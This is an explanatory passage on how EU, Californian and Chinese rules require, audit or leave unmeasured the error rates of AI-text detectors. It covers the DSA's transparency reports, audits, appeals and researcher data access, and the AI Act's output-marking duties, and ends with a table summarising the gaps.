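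Platforms must now use a common template for their transparency reports under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The European Commission's *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity on content moderation* (2026) gives late February 2026 as the deadline for the first of these reports. Most services must report at least once a year, and the largest ones twice. According to Creatives Unite's *Tech Giants File Transparency Reports Under New DSA Rules*, the template has platforms report the proportion of decisions made with full or partial automation, along with indicators of accuracy.

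A common format makes the numbers easier to find and compare. But if a platform combines its AI-text detector with its filters for spam and nudity, readers can learn almost nothing about the detector from the combined figure. For example, if a spam filter makes one million decisions with an error rate of 1% and an AI-text detector makes 10,000 with an error rate of 20%, the combined error rate is about 1.2%.

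#### Articles 17 and 20: reasons and appeals

Under Article 17, a platform that removes, hides or demotes a post for breaking the law or its own rules must give the writer specific reasons. It must also disclose whether software found the post or helped make the decision. This should help writers who would otherwise notice only that they had fewer readers. But the platform doesn't have to give the detector's score, version or error rate, so the writer may still find the decision hard to contest.

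Article 20 lets the writer complain free of charge for at least six months after the decision, except on platforms run by micro or small companies. The platform can't use software alone to decide the complaint. Under the official text published by the Council of the EU, organisations can also complain on users' behalf, and platforms should handle complaints from expert groups without undue delay. A writers' group could therefore submit its members' false flags together, which might reveal a pattern that individual appeals would miss.

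Online platforms above the small-company limit must also send their reasons to a public database. An auditor could in principle use it to count automated decisions, but the records are unreliable. Zornetta (2026), in *Beyond Self-Reporting*, notes that X reported 19,828 automated actions against posts that broke its terms of service, yet none of its database entries were marked as automated. X's auditor still found that the company had complied with the duty to submit its reasons.

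#### Articles 37 and 42: yearly audits and their publication

Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU face extra duties once the Commission designates them as "very large". Article 37 of the Digital Services Act requires them to pay an independent organisation to audit them every year and to give it access to the data and premises it needs. The independence rules, as reproduced by Prighter, exclude auditors with conflicts of interest.

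Under Article 42, these platforms must publish the audit report within three months of receiving it, though they can leave out confidential information. They must also break down the accuracy of their automated moderation by official EU language. This breakdown could be valuable for AI-text detectors, which can be much less accurate in some languages than in others.

Substack and Quora, the two platforms that most openly use Pangram on ordinary writing, were not among the 19 services in the first round of audits. Substack probably has too few EU users to qualify, in which case it can offer its detector across the EU without a yearly audit under the Act.

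#### What the published audits found

Zornetta studied all 19 reports from the first round, which the platforms published in late 2024. On the basic reporting duty in Article 15, auditors found that 12 services complied, three complied partly and three did not comply. They couldn't reach a conclusion on the remaining one, LinkedIn.

Incomplete information about automated tools was among the most common problems. X failed partly because its report left out the error rates and safeguards of its automated systems, which an auditor of detectors would want. Facebook and Instagram did not give accuracy indicators for each language, and Booking.com left out accuracy rates for five official EU languages.

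LinkedIn had no documented inventory of the processes and systems behind its transparency report, and its auditor, Deloitte, could not devise another way to check the figures. The audit came before LinkedIn claimed that views of AI slop had fallen by 40%, so it doesn't show that the claim is wrong, but it is a good reason to ask LinkedIn how it produced the number.

At the online shop Zalando, auditors applied the company's own methods to its internal data and got different numbers from those it had published. This kind of check can catch a wrong calculation or a missing record, but it can't catch a detector that misjudges human writing if the company records every flag as correct.

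Zornetta's findings on transparency give no sign that an auditor tested a detector of AI text, and the auditors' usual methods make such a test unlikely. Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Checkbox*, examined the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, focusing on recommendations, advertising and the protection of minors. The auditors followed a standard rooted in financial auditing. They inspected documents, interviewed staff, watched procedures and sometimes repeated them, usually to confirm that a control worked at a single point in time.

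Solarova and colleagues argue that this suits an accounting system better than software that responds differently to each user. They cite research that found TikTok explained 34% of the videos it showed to certain test accounts with the message "You commented on similar videos", even though those accounts had never commented on anything. An auditor who only read TikTok's description of its explanations would have missed the error.

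Instead, they propose simulating users and recording how the platform responds. For a text detector, that would mean posting texts of known authorship, much as Indicator did with images. A yearly audit could include such tests.

The second round of audit reports came out in November and December 2025, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* (2026). KPMG (2026), an accounting firm that audits platforms under the Act, concluded that results were improving but that content moderation and transparency reporting were still difficult. The audits now also cover the EU's code of conduct on disinformation, so future auditors will look more closely at how platforms handle false content, but this still doesn't test whether software can identify AI writing.

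An auditor who criticises a platform must recommend improvements, according to the DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025). The platform may respond by changing auditors. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, reports that X replaced the relatively critical FTI Consulting with BDO instead of working to implement FTI's recommendations.

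The Commission has stronger powers than these auditors. It can require a very large platform to provide data and explain its algorithms, and it can appoint its own experts and auditors to help with an investigation. It could have an expert test a platform's AI-text detector on texts whose origin is known, without relying on an auditor the platform chose. But it would need a reason to investigate, and a detector that occasionally misjudges writers may seem minor compared with illegal content.

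#### Article 40: data for researchers

Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act could give an outside auditor the records that are hardest to get. It lets approved researchers request data from very large platforms to study "systemic risks", which include threats to elections and freedom of expression. The European Commission adopted detailed rules for these requests in 2025.

A researcher studying wrongly flagged posts could ask for a random sample of posts the detector scored, along with the scores, the threshold, the platform's action and the result of any appeal. The researcher would still have to find out who or what wrote each post, but the sample would include posts that nobody appealed or complained about.

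To get approval, researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests and disclose their funding. A national regulator decides on each request. The platform can ask for changes if it thinks the data would expose trade secrets or create a security risk, and platforms seem likely to raise that objection when researchers request detector thresholds. Article 40 also gives eligible researchers a simpler route to data that is already public. That would help them collect posts to scan, but not find out which posts the platform had quietly demoted.

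Neither route covers smaller platforms or detector makers. A university could use Article 40 to ask LinkedIn for its moderation records, but not to get Pangram's training data or scans from Quora.

### The AI Act and marked text

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide AI generators to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a machine-readable form, so that the output is detectable as artificial. The marking must be effective, reliable and robust as far as this is technically feasible. Tools that only help with standard editing or don't substantially change the user's input are exempt. A chatbot that writes an article should therefore mark it, but a program that only corrects punctuation may not have to.

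Marking AI-generated content helps detectors that look for a watermark or metadata, though people can avoid or remove the marks. Marking rules do not require companies such as Pangram to measure how often their classifiers are wrong.

Article 50 also applies to organisations that publish AI text to inform the public on matters of public interest. They must disclose that a model generated or manipulated the text, whether or not it is true. They are exempt if a person has reviewed the text or it has gone through editorial control, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper can therefore publish an election report drafted by a chatbot without a label if an editor has checked it and the newspaper takes editorial responsibility. Even if a detector correctly flags the report as AI-generated, a regulator would need to know what the editor did to tell whether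 the newspaper broke the rule.

These duties started to apply on 2 August 2026. That year's amendment to the Act gave providers of generators already on the market a few extra months to add machine-readable marks. A missing mark on text from the autumn of 2026 is therefore weak evidence that a person wrote it or that a provider broke the law.

#### The code of practice

A voluntary code of practice is meant to help companies comply with Article 50. Under its first draft, from December 2025, providers would offer a free detector or interface that anyone could use to check whether content came from their system, with a confidence score for the result. Drafting continued in 2026, so an auditor should check the final wording before holding a company to these terms.

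A free tool of this kind would help an editor check a suspicious article, but each tool would recognise only its own company's output. If ten companies offered separate tools, the editor might have to run the article through all ten and could still miss text from an eleventh company's model. False positives would also add up. If each of the ten tools wrongly flagged 1% of human texts and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly flag almost 10%.

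#### Detectors in exams

Another part of the AI Act might apply directly to some detectors. It classes AI systems for detecting prohibited behaviour by students during tests as high-risk and requires their providers to state accuracy levels in the instructions, though this requirement does not apply yet. A detector sold for checking exam answers might count as high-risk, but one sold to newsrooms would not.

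### California and China

California's AI Transparency Act comes closest to making companies provide detectors. A company whose generator has more than one million monthly users must offer a free tool for checking whether its system created or altered an image, video or audio recording. The requirement doesn't cover text, so OpenAI doesn't have to help a California editor check whether ChatGPT wrote an article under this law. A 2025 amendment delayed the law's start from January to August 2026.

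China has gone further. Its labelling measures took effect on 1 September 2025, cover text and give platforms a duty to look for AI content. Generators must attach visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata. Platforms then sort posts into three groups:

| What the platform finds | How it labels the post |
|---|---|
| A hidden label in the metadata | AI-generated |
| No hidden label, but the user declares AI use | Possibly AI-generated |
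| Neither, but other signs of AI generation | Suspected AI-generated |

Text pasted into a post usually carries no metadata. If the user doesn't declare that it is AI-generated, the platform can identify it only by a visible label or other signs of AI writing, which may mean running a detector. The measures don't set a maximum false positive rate for this detection. A Chinese platform could therefore put a "suspected" label on a person's writing as part of its legal duties, and neither the writer nor the reader would know how often such labels are wrong.

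Under China's approach, unlike the EU's, readers get a warning even when neither the writer nor the generator's provider labels a text. But because platforms must look for suspicious text, more human writers risk having their work mislabeled as AI-generated. Measuring those errors therefore matters more under a rule like China's than under one that only requires providers to mark their own output.

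### Who measures, who checks and who can see

The table covers AI-text detectors only.

| Rule | Who must measure errors | Who checks the measurement | Who may see it | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTC's Workado order | Workado, if it advertises how well its detector works | The FTC, if it asks for the records | The FTC | No outside test, no duty to publish, and no other maker bound |
| DSA, most platforms | The platform, if it uses the detector for moderation | Regulators, if they investigate | Anyone can see the reported figure | No yearly audit, no definition of "error", and small companies exempt |
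| DSA, very large platforms | The platform, under the same condition | An auditor it pays, and the Commission if it investigates | Anyone can see the figure and the audit report, minus confidential parts | No duty to test on texts of known authorship |
| DSA, researchers' access | Nobody | Approved researchers can study the platform's data | The researchers, who can publish their findings | Smaller platforms and detector makers not covered |
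| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Nobody, for detectors that judge writing style | Nobody | Nobody | Covers marks in the output, not mistakes about human writing |
| California's act | Nobody | Nobody | Nobody | Text left out |
| China's labelling measures | Nobody, although platforms must label suspected AI text | Regulators can check whether platforms label posts | Readers see the label, not its error rate | No limit on false positives |
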